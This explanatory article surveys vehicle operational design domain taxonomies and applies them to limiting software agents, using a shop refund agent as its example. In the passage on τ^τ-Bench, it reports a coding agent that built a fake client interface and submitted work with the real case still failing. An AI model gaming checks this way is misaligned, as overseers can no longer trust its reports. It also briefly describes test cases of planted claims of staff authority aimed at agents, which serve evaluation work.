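# Operational design domain taxonomies for automated vehicles and their use for bounding software agents

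## What an operational design domain is, and what a software agent is

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, including the roads, speeds, weather and hours. Engineers write these descriptions from shared lists of properties, called taxonomies. Each property, such as road type, rainfall or traffic, is called an attribute. The British Standards Institution published a taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization has its own, ISO 34503.

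A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. As with automated vehicles, companies that deploy an agent have to decide where it should work and where it should stop. Vehicle engineers have been writing down such limits since at least 2014, so their taxonomies are an obvious place to look for a method.

### The definition

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The April 2021 edition defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a single feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that operates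 only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on one prescribed route.

Each feature of a car has exactly one domain, however many variables define it, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two domains. A feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The seaport truck is therefore outside its domain at midnight, even on the right road.

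The word "designed" is important here because the manufacturer decides what the ODD is. SAE International notes in a footnote that the reasons may be commercial, such as expected revenue or appetite for risk, as well as technical. Other documents make a stronger claim. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which is the text of PAS 1883, uses the SAE wording in its list of definitions, but its introduction describes the ODD as the environment in which the system can drive safely. A manufacturer can declare a domain and be wrong about how the system behaves there, so it's better to read an ODD as a declaration of intent and to treat safety inside it as something the manufacturer still has to show.

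The moment at which a feature leaves its ODD is not always sharply defined. SAE describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade briefly, the feature continues by using its digital map and following the car ahead, but when they fade for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

### The driving task, the levels and the safe stop

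The system performs the dynamic driving task, or "driving task" for short, inside its domain. This task covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to set off, which someone else makes.

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, three of which are relevant here. The levels differ in which parts of the driving task the human and the system each perform.

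- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road and supervises the system throughout.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals for help.
- At Level 4 the system performs the whole task inside its ODD and also deals with its own failures and exits from the domain, so nobody needs to be ready to drive.

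Level 5 has no ODD, because a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers only Levels 3 to 5. Waymo's driverless taxis are a familiar example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from them to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach. In September 2026, SAE International published a new edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, with plainer one-line labels. Levels 3 and 4 are now both labelled "automated driving under defined conditions". They differ in whether a human may have to drive. According to the new edition, these labels are not the definitions.

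A high level of automation doesn't imply a demanding domain, so a buyer learns almost nothing from "Level 4" without also knowing the ODD. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but on fixed tracks behind barriers, where very little can go wrong. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer.

The levels also differ in whether the feature or the driver keeps its use within the domain. Under J3016, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor the limits of their domain and prevent anyone from engaging them outside it. At Level 2, the driver decides whether it's appropriate to switch the feature on.

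SAE calls the response to a system failure or an exit from the ODD the fallback. At Level 3, the system alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then either drives on or stops the car. At Level 4, the system itself must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The system may simply stop in its lane, or it may do more. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. An ADS may briefly operate outside its ODD during the fallback, since the alternative would be to switch off in moving traffic.

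The arrangement depends on a stopped car usually being safer than a moving one that can't handle the conditions. The same isn't generally true of software, since a program that halts after taking a payment but before recording it may leave things worse than if it had finished.

### Why anyone writes one

One reason to define an ODD is to tell people what the system can't do. Khastgir uses the phrase "informed safety" for the state in which users know a system's capabilities and limits, and treats defining the ODD as the first step towards it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) wrote its guidance on describing ODDs for manufacturers who have to explain their driverless fleets to public agencies and the general public. A buyer can also use an ODD to tell manufacturers what it wants. Under PAS 1883, for example, a city council may write an ODD as part of a tender for a driverless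 bus service.

Another reason to define an operational design domain is to work out what to test. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for automotive software and testing, compares a low-speed shuttle with a motorway chauffeur system. The shuttle's domain may be a set of predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while the motorway system's domain may be four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. A cyclist cutting across at a junction is therefore a central test case for the shuttle and close to irrelevant for the motorway system.

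Engineers use the ODD to design test environments and simulations, and to judge whether their training data covers enough. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins warns that if they leave an important condition out of the ODD, they may never consider it in that work, and the vehicle then meets the hazard on the road. One of Hawkins's examples is a camera that performs poorly when bright sun strikes it at an oblique angle. An ODD with no entry for lighting gives engineers no reason to test for low sun. Published taxonomies help by reminding engineers of conditions that others have found to matter, but Hawkins points out that none can guarantee completeness. Adding more detail doesn't fully solve the problem, because a very detailed ODD becomes too large to handle. The suggested compromise is to start with coarse entries and refine those where detail turns out to affect the vehicle.

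The last reason is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Without stated conditions, the developer has no definite claim to argue for. In Hawkins's account, the developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a human or stopping. If the evidence for safety inside the domain isn't good enough, the developer may have to shrink the domain. This is useful because it lets the developer of a partly capable system make a narrower claim instead of waiting or overclaiming.

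Regulators have taken up the same approach. ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*) applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4 and lists the development of safety cases among its uses. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations rest on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation, would require manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitor their vehicles after release.

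### Software agents

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools, which are software it can operate by writing requests in a set format. A tool might be a command line, a web browser or an interface to a payments company. In *Agent Evaluation*, Wolfe says the simplest definition of an agent is a language model that "autonomously uses tools in a loop". The model reads its instructions and writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until the task is done or something stops it.

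That ordinary software is called the harness. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined an agent harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. Anthropic uses "scaffold" to mean the same thing, but not everybody does. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how the field's terms blur as people reuse them in different contexts. A harness can limit an agent because every tool call goes through it, so it can pass a call on, block it, or hold it until a person has reviewed it.

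Permissions are the rules that determine which calls go through. They may be set in the harness or in the account the agent uses. They can easily differ from what the operator intends. For example, a shop may want its agent to make only small refunds but give it a payments key that also works for large ones. The set of conditions and actions within which the operator intends the agent to work is the agent's operating envelope, the closest counterpart to an ODD. Permissions are one way of enforcing it.

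The longer agents work alone, the more they need limits. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, by yx-yan, summarises an account by Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran in which one prompt to Claude produced a decent prototype in 20 minutes for $9. Given the same prompt, a harness that ran three agents took six hours, cost $200 and produced software that actually worked. A person probably wouldn't read every tool call during a six-hour run.

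### A refund agent

A much smaller agent, for example, handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads orders and customer emails, issues refunds of up to £100 through a payments interface, and sends replies.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness passes the email to the model, and the model requests the order record, which lists one kettle, priced at £38 and delivered last week. The model requests a refund of £38. The harness checks the request against its permissions and passes it to the payments interface, which confirms the payment. The model then writes an apology, and the harness sends it.

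The agent's reply does not prove that the refund was made. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books flights. It may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, anyone checking whether the shop's agent stayed within its limits should look at the payments record before the emails.

The shop might write the agent's envelope like this:

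> The agent handles emails from customers about orders they placed with this shop. It may read those emails and those orders, refund up to £100 on an order through the payments interface, and reply to the customer who wrote.

Only the first sentence looks much like an ODD. It states the circumstances in which the agent should work, as "daylight, on the base" does for a vehicle. The other three sentences, and so most of this envelope, concern what the agent may do. An ODD can include such limits too, as the military vehicle's 25 mph speed cap does, but it mostly describes the vehicle's surroundings.

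The envelope also leaves many cases unsettled, such as when a customer writes in Polish, asks for a second £60 refund on an order that has already had one, or pastes in a paragraph that claims to come from the shop's manager. People who write vehicle ODDs regularly meet gaps like these, and their taxonomies include ways to handle them. PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 divide the world into three top-level branches, arrange attributes in hierarchies beneath them, and allow limits that depend on one another. Anyone who uses such a scheme must also choose a default for conditions that the specification leaves out, a machine-readable format, and a way to measure each attribute and enforce its limits while the system runs. All of this was developed for roads, weather and traffic. Which of the structural choices still work for a refund agent, whose environment is mostly text written by strangers?

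## The attributes that vehicle standards list

A vehicle taxonomy mostly lists ordinary things, such as kerbs, fog, roundabouts and bus lanes. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 is a good one to read in full, because the international standard was developed from it. Khastgir presents the list as a minimum. Anyone writing an ODD may add attributes to suit their surroundings, provided the additions don't conflict with the existing ones. All attributes count as equally important.

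The standards group these attributes into three top-level categories. Scenery consists of fixed features, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are mainly the weather and the state of the air. Dynamic elements are things that can move, including the automated vehicle itself, which the standards call the subject vehicle.

### Scenery

Scenery has six parts: zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed road structures and temporary road structures. Zones are areas with special rules or conditions, such as school zones, traffic management zones, whole regions or states, and geofenced areas, which have a boundary on a digital map. They also include interference zones, where dense foliage or tall buildings weaken the positioning signal. Junctions are either roundabouts or intersections, and Khastgir recognises five kinds of roundabout, each with or without traffic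 signals. Special structures include bridges, tunnels, toll plazas and rail crossings. Fixed road structures include buildings, street lights, bollards and vegetation, and temporary ones include roadworks, detours and refuse collection.

The drivable area takes up more of the document than the other five parts together. The term is wider than "road" because low-speed shuttles may run on pedestrian paths. It has six subdivisions of its own:

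- **Type** covers motorways, A-roads, B-roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space, where vehicles mix with pedestrians or cyclists. (The text announces five types and then lists these seven.) Motorways divide again into those with and without active traffic management. Each road type has one or more speed limits.
- **Geometry** describes the road from three directions. From above, it is straight or curved, and the author gives the radius of the curves. In cross-section, it may be divided or undivided and have pavements, edge barriers or several types of lane side by side. Along its length, it goes up, down or stays level.
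- **Lane specification** covers the dimensions, markings, number and type of lanes, and whether traffic keeps left or right. The types include bus, cycle, tram and emergency lanes.
- **Signs** give information, warnings or rules. Each kind may be fixed or variable, and permanent or temporary.
- **Edge** is the outer limit of the roadway. It may be a painted line, a paved, gravel or grass shoulder, a solid barrier, or nothing at all.
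- **Surface** covers what the road is made of, how damaged it is and what is lying on it.

To exclude puddles, an author uses the attribute "standing water", which is at the fifth level of the hierarchy, under scenery, drivable area, surface and surface conditions. The other six surface conditions are ice, flooding, mirage, snow, a wet road and contamination by things such as leaves, oil or mud. Khastgir separates flooding from standing water by cause. A road floods when more water arrives than the drains can carry away, while standing water collects in a dip. Mirage is listed because light reflecting off the road can confuse sensors.

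Khastgir lists ice and puddles under scenery, presumably because they change how the road behaves. They could reasonably be grouped with rain instead, since they come from the weather and aren't permanent features of a road.

### Weather, light and signals

Environmental conditions divide into weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Under weather, Khastgir lists wind, rainfall and snowfall. An ODD gives wind in metres per second and rainfall in millimetres per hour, and must state the interval over which each is measured. There are also optional named bands. Rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. Snowfall is difficult to measure directly, so its bands are based on visibility. Snow is light when visibility is more than 1 km and heavy when it is less than 0.5 km.

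Particulates are anything else in the air that obscures the view: fog and mist, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash, and marine particles on coasts.

Illumination includes day, night, cloud cover and artificial light, such as street lamps or the headlights of oncoming vehicles. For daytime, the author can specify the height of the sun and whether it is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side. This entry covers the low sun in Hawkins's camera example. The 2020 list mentions temperature only in a note, along with humidity, hail, freezing rain and solar flares, as something an author may want to consider.

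Connectivity is the vehicle's ability to exchange data with other vehicles and roadside equipment, and to work out its position from satellites. An author needs to specify it only if the vehicle can't drive safely without it. The positioning entries are the satellite systems Galileo, GLONASS and GPS, and the communication entries are mobile networks from 2G to 5G, satellite links and a form of Wi-Fi designed for vehicles.

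Khastgir's taxonomy puts mobile phone signals in the same branch as fog, environmental conditions, but defines that branch as "weather and other atmospheric conditions", which doesn't cover connectivity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) changed the definition when it turned the taxonomy into a global standard. *Road Vehicles* (2023) adds connectivity by name, along with any other condition of the environment that isn't scenery, so the branch is now partly a catch-all category.

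Signal problems can also be recorded in two places in PAS 1883. If tall buildings block GPS on one street, an author can record an interference zone under scenery or interference as a property of the positioning signal under connectivity. Both are correct, so two authors could write different-looking specifications for the same street.

### Traffic and the vehicle itself

The dynamic branch is the shortest and has two parts, traffic and the subject vehicle. For traffic, an author can specify the density, volume and flow rate, the types of road user, and whether special vehicles such as ambulances are present. Khastgir counts animals among the types, as well as vulnerable road users, meaning people more exposed to injury than someone in a car, such as pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders.

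Whether something counts as a dynamic element or as scenery seems to depend on whether it can leave its place, rather than whether it is moving or changing. Parked cars are traffic, and therefore dynamic elements, even though they are standing still. ISO notes that scenery includes traffic lights and movable bridges.

Speed is the only required attribute for the subject vehicle. Authors may also list routes fixed in advance and manoeuvres the vehicle can perform, such as changing lanes or turning right. Khastgir suggests that a list of manoeuvres could help describe a reduced mode of operation, for example after a fault. Speed, routes and manoeuvres are the only attributes that concern what the vehicle itself does.

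The 2020 list has no attribute for time of day, although the definition of an ODD mentions time-of-day restrictions. A developer can use the illumination attribute to restrict a vehicle to daylight, but would have to add an attribute to keep it off the roads at 8.30 on weekday mornings, or try to express that restriction through traffic density.

### A trial in a London park

The Capri project held an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and Khastgir includes its ODD as a worked example. Put together from the two versions in the document, it reads roughly as follows:

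- The vehicle runs only in shared space. It doesn't use motorways, A-roads, B-roads, minor roads, slip roads or parking areas.
- The path may be straight or curved, and may go up, down or stay level.
- The surface may be uniform or made of segments such as slabs, but not loose. Cracks and swells are acceptable. Potholes and ruts are not.
- The surface may be wet, with small depths of snow or standing water, but not icy or flooded.
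- Wind may reach 15 m/s and rain 10 mm/h. Snow may be light or moderate.
- The vehicle may run by day or night, under cloud and in artificial light.
- It may meet vulnerable road users, animals and other non-motorised traffic.

On the optional scales, rainfall of 10 mm/h is at the lower end of heavy rain, and a wind of 15 m/s is a near gale, which AVSC describes as wind that moves whole trees. The vehicle's designers evidently expected it to work in poor British weather and very simple traffic.

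The taxonomy also fits a park rather badly. In the checklist version, 19 of the 44 rows are marked "not applicable" because shared space has no lanes, road signs or marked edges. "Not applicable" is a useful third answer beside yes and no because it shows that someone considered the attribute and found nothing of the kind there.

The two versions of the Capri ODD don't quite match. In the checklist, the vehicle can handle snow and standing water at "small depths only". The text version lists both as allowed conditions without a depth limit. The checklist covers only the drivable area, so the limits on wind, rain and road users appear only in the text.

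Both versions also lack entries for fog, connectivity and the vehicle's speed, although Khastgir makes speed a required attribute. The checklist has rows for six of the seven surface conditions but leaves out contamination, which includes fallen leaves, even though the trial took place in a park. These omissions don't show that the trial was unsafe, since its organisers may have dealt with speed and leaves in other documents. But a person who had only this ODD couldn't tell whether the vehicle was meant to run in fog. A good list of attributes doesn't ensure that people fill it in completely, even in an example published by a standards body.

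### From a British specification to an international standard

BSI (2020) announced PAS 1883 on 11 August 2020, and it took effect on 31 August. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full British Standard, and BSI can produce one quickly when an industry needs it. The UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles funded PAS 1883, and Khastgir, of the University of Warwick, was the technical author. The steering group included the self-driving companies Wayve and Five AI, the insurer AXA XL, Oxfordshire County Council, the mapping agency Ordnance Survey and the Met Office, the national weather service.

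American and Canadian authors had already published lists that served much the same purpose when BSI called PAS 1883 the first taxonomy for specifying an ODD, so BSI's claim is true only in a narrow sense.

ISO 34503 followed on 8 August 2023. ISO kept the three branches and most of the headings beneath them, but made several additions. Air temperature, previously in a note, became an entry of its own. ISO's draft, circulated in July 2022, listed outside air temperature as a separate heading beside weather, but the published standard includes it under weather.

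Clause 12 is a larger addition and covers how to write down an ODD. Khastgir had left the format open, offering a checklist and a text version only as examples. ISO sets requirements for human readability, for including and excluding conditions, for expressing relationships between attributes and for drawing objective boundaries. It also refers to ASAM OpenODD, then in development, as a format standard for the same purpose.

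ISO also added two annexes, neither of which contains requirements. One gives examples of ODDs from several regions. The other introduces "operational design conditions", which extend the ODD to include aspects of the vehicle's interior. A description of roads and weather would miss a problem inside the vehicle when all external conditions are fine. For software, the equivalent might be an agent whose inbox and tools are as expected but whose underlying model has just changed.

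BSI promised in the foreword to PAS 1883 that it would withdraw the document once its content appeared in, or as, a British Standard, but the two taxonomies coexisted for more than a year and a half. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, listed both as current standards. BSI withdrew the 2020 edition on 25 March 2025.

BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), published as PAS 1883:2025, is a free guide to using the ISO standard. BSI removed the content that ISO had superseded, explained the grammar of ODD statements further and added examples. The guide also extends the ISO taxonomy with attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. In the consultation draft, BSI promised detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain across space and time. Citations of PAS 1883 now need to include the year, because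 the 2020 edition is itself a taxonomy rather than a guide to one.

The withdrawn edition of PAS 1883 is still present in software, where its quirks can persist. Gaia-X 4 PLC-AAD's *openlabel Classes* lists 243 terms for labelling driving data, and many of the definitions only cite a clause of PAS 1883. Khastgir placed the vehicle form of Wi-Fi under both communication between vehicles and communication with roadside equipment, and the project gave it a separate entry for each.

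### How other groups divided the same roads

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) two years before PAS 1883. Its scheme has six top-level categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. The scheme was intended for deriving test cases from an ODD.

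In the same year, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo published an ontology, a structured vocabulary for the world in which automated vehicles operate. One part covers the structure of roads, and the other covers road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions. Czarnecki gives animals their own heading, whereas Khastgir classifies them as a type of traffic.

AVSC, an industry consortium, published a lexicon in April 2020 that lists seven groups of attributes: weather, road surface conditions, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects and connectivity.

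The differences are easiest to see with a few attributes that every developer has to deal with:

| Scheme | Speed limits | Connectivity | School zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2018 | Operational constraints | A category of its own | Zones, a category of its own |
| AVSC, 2020 | Roadway infrastructure | A group of its own | Operational constraints |
| Khastgir, PAS 1883:2020 | Scenery, with the type of road | Environmental conditions | Scenery, under zones |

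Each row of the table classifies speed limits and school zones differently. ISO 34503 follows PAS 1883 in placing connectivity under environmental conditions and zones under scenery. The placement of wet roads varies even more. The NHTSA report treats weather-induced road conditions as environmental, AVSC puts road surfaces in a separate group, and Khastgir places them deep within the scenery category.

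A school zone can reasonably be classified as scenery, because it is a place on a map, or as a constraint on how the vehicle operates, because its rules change at certain hours. AVSC uses "operational constraints" for things other than weather that alter the operating environment, so it groups school zones with rush hour and planned hours of service. The last two are the time-of-day attributes that PAS 1883 lacks.

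AVSC also disagrees with PAS 1883 about how to start defining an operational design domain. Khastgir's list of drivable areas starts with classes of road, so an author can permit motorways and exclude minor roads. AVSC calls this the top-down approach and advises against it. It argues that highway authorities apply the classes subjectively and inconsistently, and that a class leaves out too many features of the individual road. It recommends a bottom-up approach, in which the developer maps the actual routes, records what is on them, tests the vehicle there to find what it must avoid, and then writes a narrative of what is and isn't permitted.

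The two approaches suit different products. A robotaxi company can survey every street it serves, and its list of streets will be more reliable than any description of their type. The seaport truck in SAE International's definition also has a bottom-up domain, because it follows one prescribed route. A carmaker selling a motorway feature to private owners needs to describe a class of road, because customers expect the feature to work on motorways the company has never surveyed. Both approaches also apply to software agents. The shop's refund agent works with one payments interface and one order database, which somebody could survey completely, while an agent that browses the open web meets sites its developers have never seen.

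The French project PRISSMA arranged its taxonomy as a tree with only three levels and proposed a metric for every attribute. SAE International began work on a taxonomy under the number J3259. Straub's *Taxonomy and Definition of Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Driving Automation Systems* presented a draft framework at a conference in July 2022, when J3259 was still a new work item. No published edition seems to have followed. AVSC had hoped its lexicon would serve as a foundation for formal standards of this kind.

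These taxonomies all describe the same task, and some draw on others, but they group the attributes differently. NHTSA has six top-level groups, AVSC has seven and Khastgir has three. AVSC cites the NHTSA report for its zones and operational constraints. Khastgir's list of zones follows NHTSA's almost item by item, but puts zones under scenery, while NHTSA makes them a top-level category.

AVSC and Khastgir agree closely on numbers that meteorologists had already settled. Both set the boundary between moderate and heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h, classify snow as heavy when visibility falls below half a kilometre, and use the Beaufort scale for wind. There was no existing convention for whether to classify a school zone as a place or a constraint.

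The way a scheme groups its attributes can affect what a reader concludes about a vehicle. Under AVSC's approach, a manufacturer that includes a route needn't mention a school zone on it, because including the route implies that the vehicle can cope with the zone. A reader used to a PAS 1883 checklist, with a row for each attribute, might take the omission to mean that nobody had considered the school zone. A city that receives one ODD of each kind would have to translate between them before comparing the two vehicles.

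Highway engineers classified roads and junctions long before cars were automated, yet the experts who drew on that work still didn't agree on one set of top-level branches. People who write taxonomies for software agents have much less to draw on, so they probably shouldn't expect to find a single correct set either. Including the detailed entries matters more than how they are grouped. For example, an entry for the language of an incoming email would help the shop whichever branch it was in.

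## Designed conditions, expected conditions and present conditions

Engineers can use the same list of attributes to describe what they designed a vehicle for, what a town is like, or what surrounds the vehicle at this moment. ISO (2023) gives each description its own name:

- The ODD is still what the system was designed for, as SAE International defines it.
- The target operational domain (TOD) is the "set of operating conditions in which an ADS will be expected to operate".
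- The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions that "exists presently in the immediate vicinity of an ADS".

All three definitions cover the same kinds of condition. ISO also defines "operational domain" as any set of such conditions, whether in a real place or a synthetic test.

The ODD specifies the conditions a system is designed for, the TOD describes the place where it is expected to operate, and the COD describes the conditions it is in now. They change for different reasons, and different people know about the changes. A manufacturer can extend the ODD by fitting a better camera. A city changes the TOD when it opens a cycle lane. Fog can change the COD within minutes, and only the vehicle's sensors or somebody watching the vehicle can detect it. Keeping the descriptions separate also lets people reuse them, since a town needs only one TOD for all the vehicles that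 might enter it, and a manufacturer can use the same ODD in every town where it hopes to sell.

### Which domain contains the other

Clause 5 of ISO 34503 describes the relationship between the ODD and the TOD in different ways. It first states that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, so the place includes everything the vehicle was designed for and more. Two paragraphs later, it states that the ODD of any system operating within a TOD can generally be expected to be a superset of the TOD, and the clause ends by allowing either relationship.

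The drafting history suggests how this happened. In ISO's (2022) draft, the clause had only one such statement, and it concerned the operational domain in general, which would usually contain the ODD. The draft also defined the TOD as the real-world conditions that a system "may experience", and BSI (2023) used much the same definition. The published standard instead uses "will be expected to operate", which is closer to a requirement. A TOD that describes a real town will tend to be larger than the ODD, because the town nearly always has something in it that the vehicle's designers didn't plan for. If the TOD is a list of requirements, a vehicle that meets them all has an ODD at least as large as the TOD.

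Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the relations mathematically. The operational domain is the set of all possible combinations of attribute values. With three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and a yes-or-no attribute for pedestrians, it has six elements. If the specification allows only motorways without pedestrians, the ODD contains just one of the six. The COD is the single combination that currently holds, and the vehicle is inside its ODD if that combination meets the specification. Software can check this automatically.

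In this scheme the ODD is always a subset of the operational domain, because the operational domain includes everything. But the ODD isn't always a subset of the conditions in a particular place. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) also defines the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, but limits that domain to one region and its conditions over a stated period. A vehicle designed for snow and sent to a town that never gets any wouldn't fit that definition, because its ODD would include conditions outside the town's operational domain.

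What matters for safety is whether the place has conditions that the design doesn't cover:

- If the ODD contains the TOD, the designers meant the vehicle to cope with everything anyone has recorded about the town. The safety case then rests mainly on showing that it drives well inside its domain. It still needs a fallback, because ISO warns that no practical ODD covers every attribute or occurrence in a TOD.
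- If the TOD contains the ODD, the vehicle will meet conditions outside its design, perhaps every day. ISO calls for risk mitigation here. The safety case depends heavily on detecting each exit and stopping safely, and every exit is another chance for one of those to fail.
- Each domain may also have something the other lacks, a case that clause 5 leaves out. A vehicle designed for snow but not for trams may be sent to a snowless town with trams. Its ability to handle snow does nothing about the trams, so it needs the same precautions as in the previous case.

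The shape of the overlap can matter as well as its size. Remotely driven vehicles need a stable network, and *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* describes how patchy coverage breaks their ODD into "ODD-Islands". Such a vehicle might be able to operate in most of a town but not drive across it.

### Comparing a city with a vehicle

ASAM's *OpenODD* concept paper compares a description of an imaginary city with one of an imaginary vehicle. ASAM calls both descriptions ODDs, but in ISO's terms the city's is a TOD, because it lists what any vehicle should expect there.

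| Attribute | City | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Traffic at up to 60 km/h | Its own maximum is 50 km/h | No obstacle |
| Traffic density | Low, medium or high | Low or medium | Gap: high density |
| Road users | No lorries | No cyclists | Gap: cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog or snow | Sun or rain | Gap: fog and snow |

In the first row, the city's figure of 60 km/h is for other traffic, while the vehicle's figure of 50 km/h is for itself. ASAM explains that the vehicle only has to cope with others travelling at 60 km/h and needn't reach that speed, so a program that simply compared the two numbers would wrongly report a gap. There would be a gap on a motorway where the law admits only vehicles capable of 60 km/h.

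The other three rows contain real gaps, and ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not enter the city in automated mode. This rule is strict because any gap excludes the vehicle. An operator following ISO's more flexible account might treat the gaps differently. It can keep the vehicle in the depot when snow is forecast, but it can't plan around cyclists in the same way because they may appear on any street at any time.

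Each domain in this example has something the other lacks, since the vehicle can handle lorries and the city has none. ASAM's diagram of the city also shows motorway ramps and exits, which are missing from the vehicle's diagram, but the written result doesn't mention them. They may be another gap, depending on how a reader treats conditions that a specification leaves out.

ASAM also sketches a way to score how similar two ODDs are, by dividing the number of conditions in both by the number in at least one. For the weather row, the score is two out of four, or 0.5. If the vehicle could handle all four kinds of weather and the city had only sun and rain, the score would still be 0.5, although the vehicle would have no weather gap. A city therefore can't use a similarity score to decide whether to let a vehicle in.

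ISO requires the developer to write an ODD but only recommends comparing it with the stakeholders' requirements before deployment.

### The refund agent in one shop

Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a developer. The ODD corresponds to the range of conditions in which the developer tested the agent, perhaps emails in English and a payments interface that always responds immediately. The TOD corresponds to this shop's actual systems and customers. The COD corresponds to the state of one session: who is writing, which order they mean, and what the tools have returned so far.

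Some mismatches exist before any customer writes. For example, the shop may know that a tenth of its customers write in Polish, while the developer knows that it tested only English. Either could notice the gap by asking the other, but they may never ask.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI coding agents handle this stage. The coding agents built customer-service agents for simulated clients, some of whom had requirements that appeared in no document. The finished agents scored 0.16 on average when the coding agent asked the client no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more, though the more careful coding agents may also have been better in other ways. The researchers also planted faults in some clients' interfaces. Every coding agent noticed when a booking timed out after going through, but none noticed that search results continued on a further page.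 One coding agent couldn't get its booking process to work with the client's interface, so it wrote an imitation of the interface, used that as its tested envelope, and submitted the work with the real case still failing.

Real customers can also differ from the ones used in testing. Developers often test service agents on customers simulated by language models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

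*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers can either understate or overstate how often an agent succeeds with real ones. On retail tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model may score quite differently, but a shop would still need to know which dialects of English the developer had tested.

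A single session can fall outside the tested envelope even when the shop generally matches it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task with two similar-looking customer accounts, and another where a customer's comment claims that a staff member already agreed to a full refund. Neither the developer nor the shop could know about such a case in advance. The harness could catch some account mix-ups by checking the sender's address against the order, and a staff member could say whether anyone had promised the refund.

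The shop can also change after somebody has described it, so the description no longer fits a session. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report on a food-delivery service agent that works in seven regions. Business owners revise its procedures, tools and prompts on their own schedule, including while a version is in use, and whoever tested the agent may not know about the changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore run a round-the-clock inspection process that checks each conversation against the policy in force at the time. A later stage separates the model's errors from faults in the procedures, tools or harness. This process catches problems after customers have met them, but a short trial is unlikely to catch them at all. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day controlled experiment with a support agent, followed by about five weeks of monitoring,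 and acknowledges that this doesn't establish robustness to changes in requests, product rules or back-end systems.

### Who writes an agent's envelope

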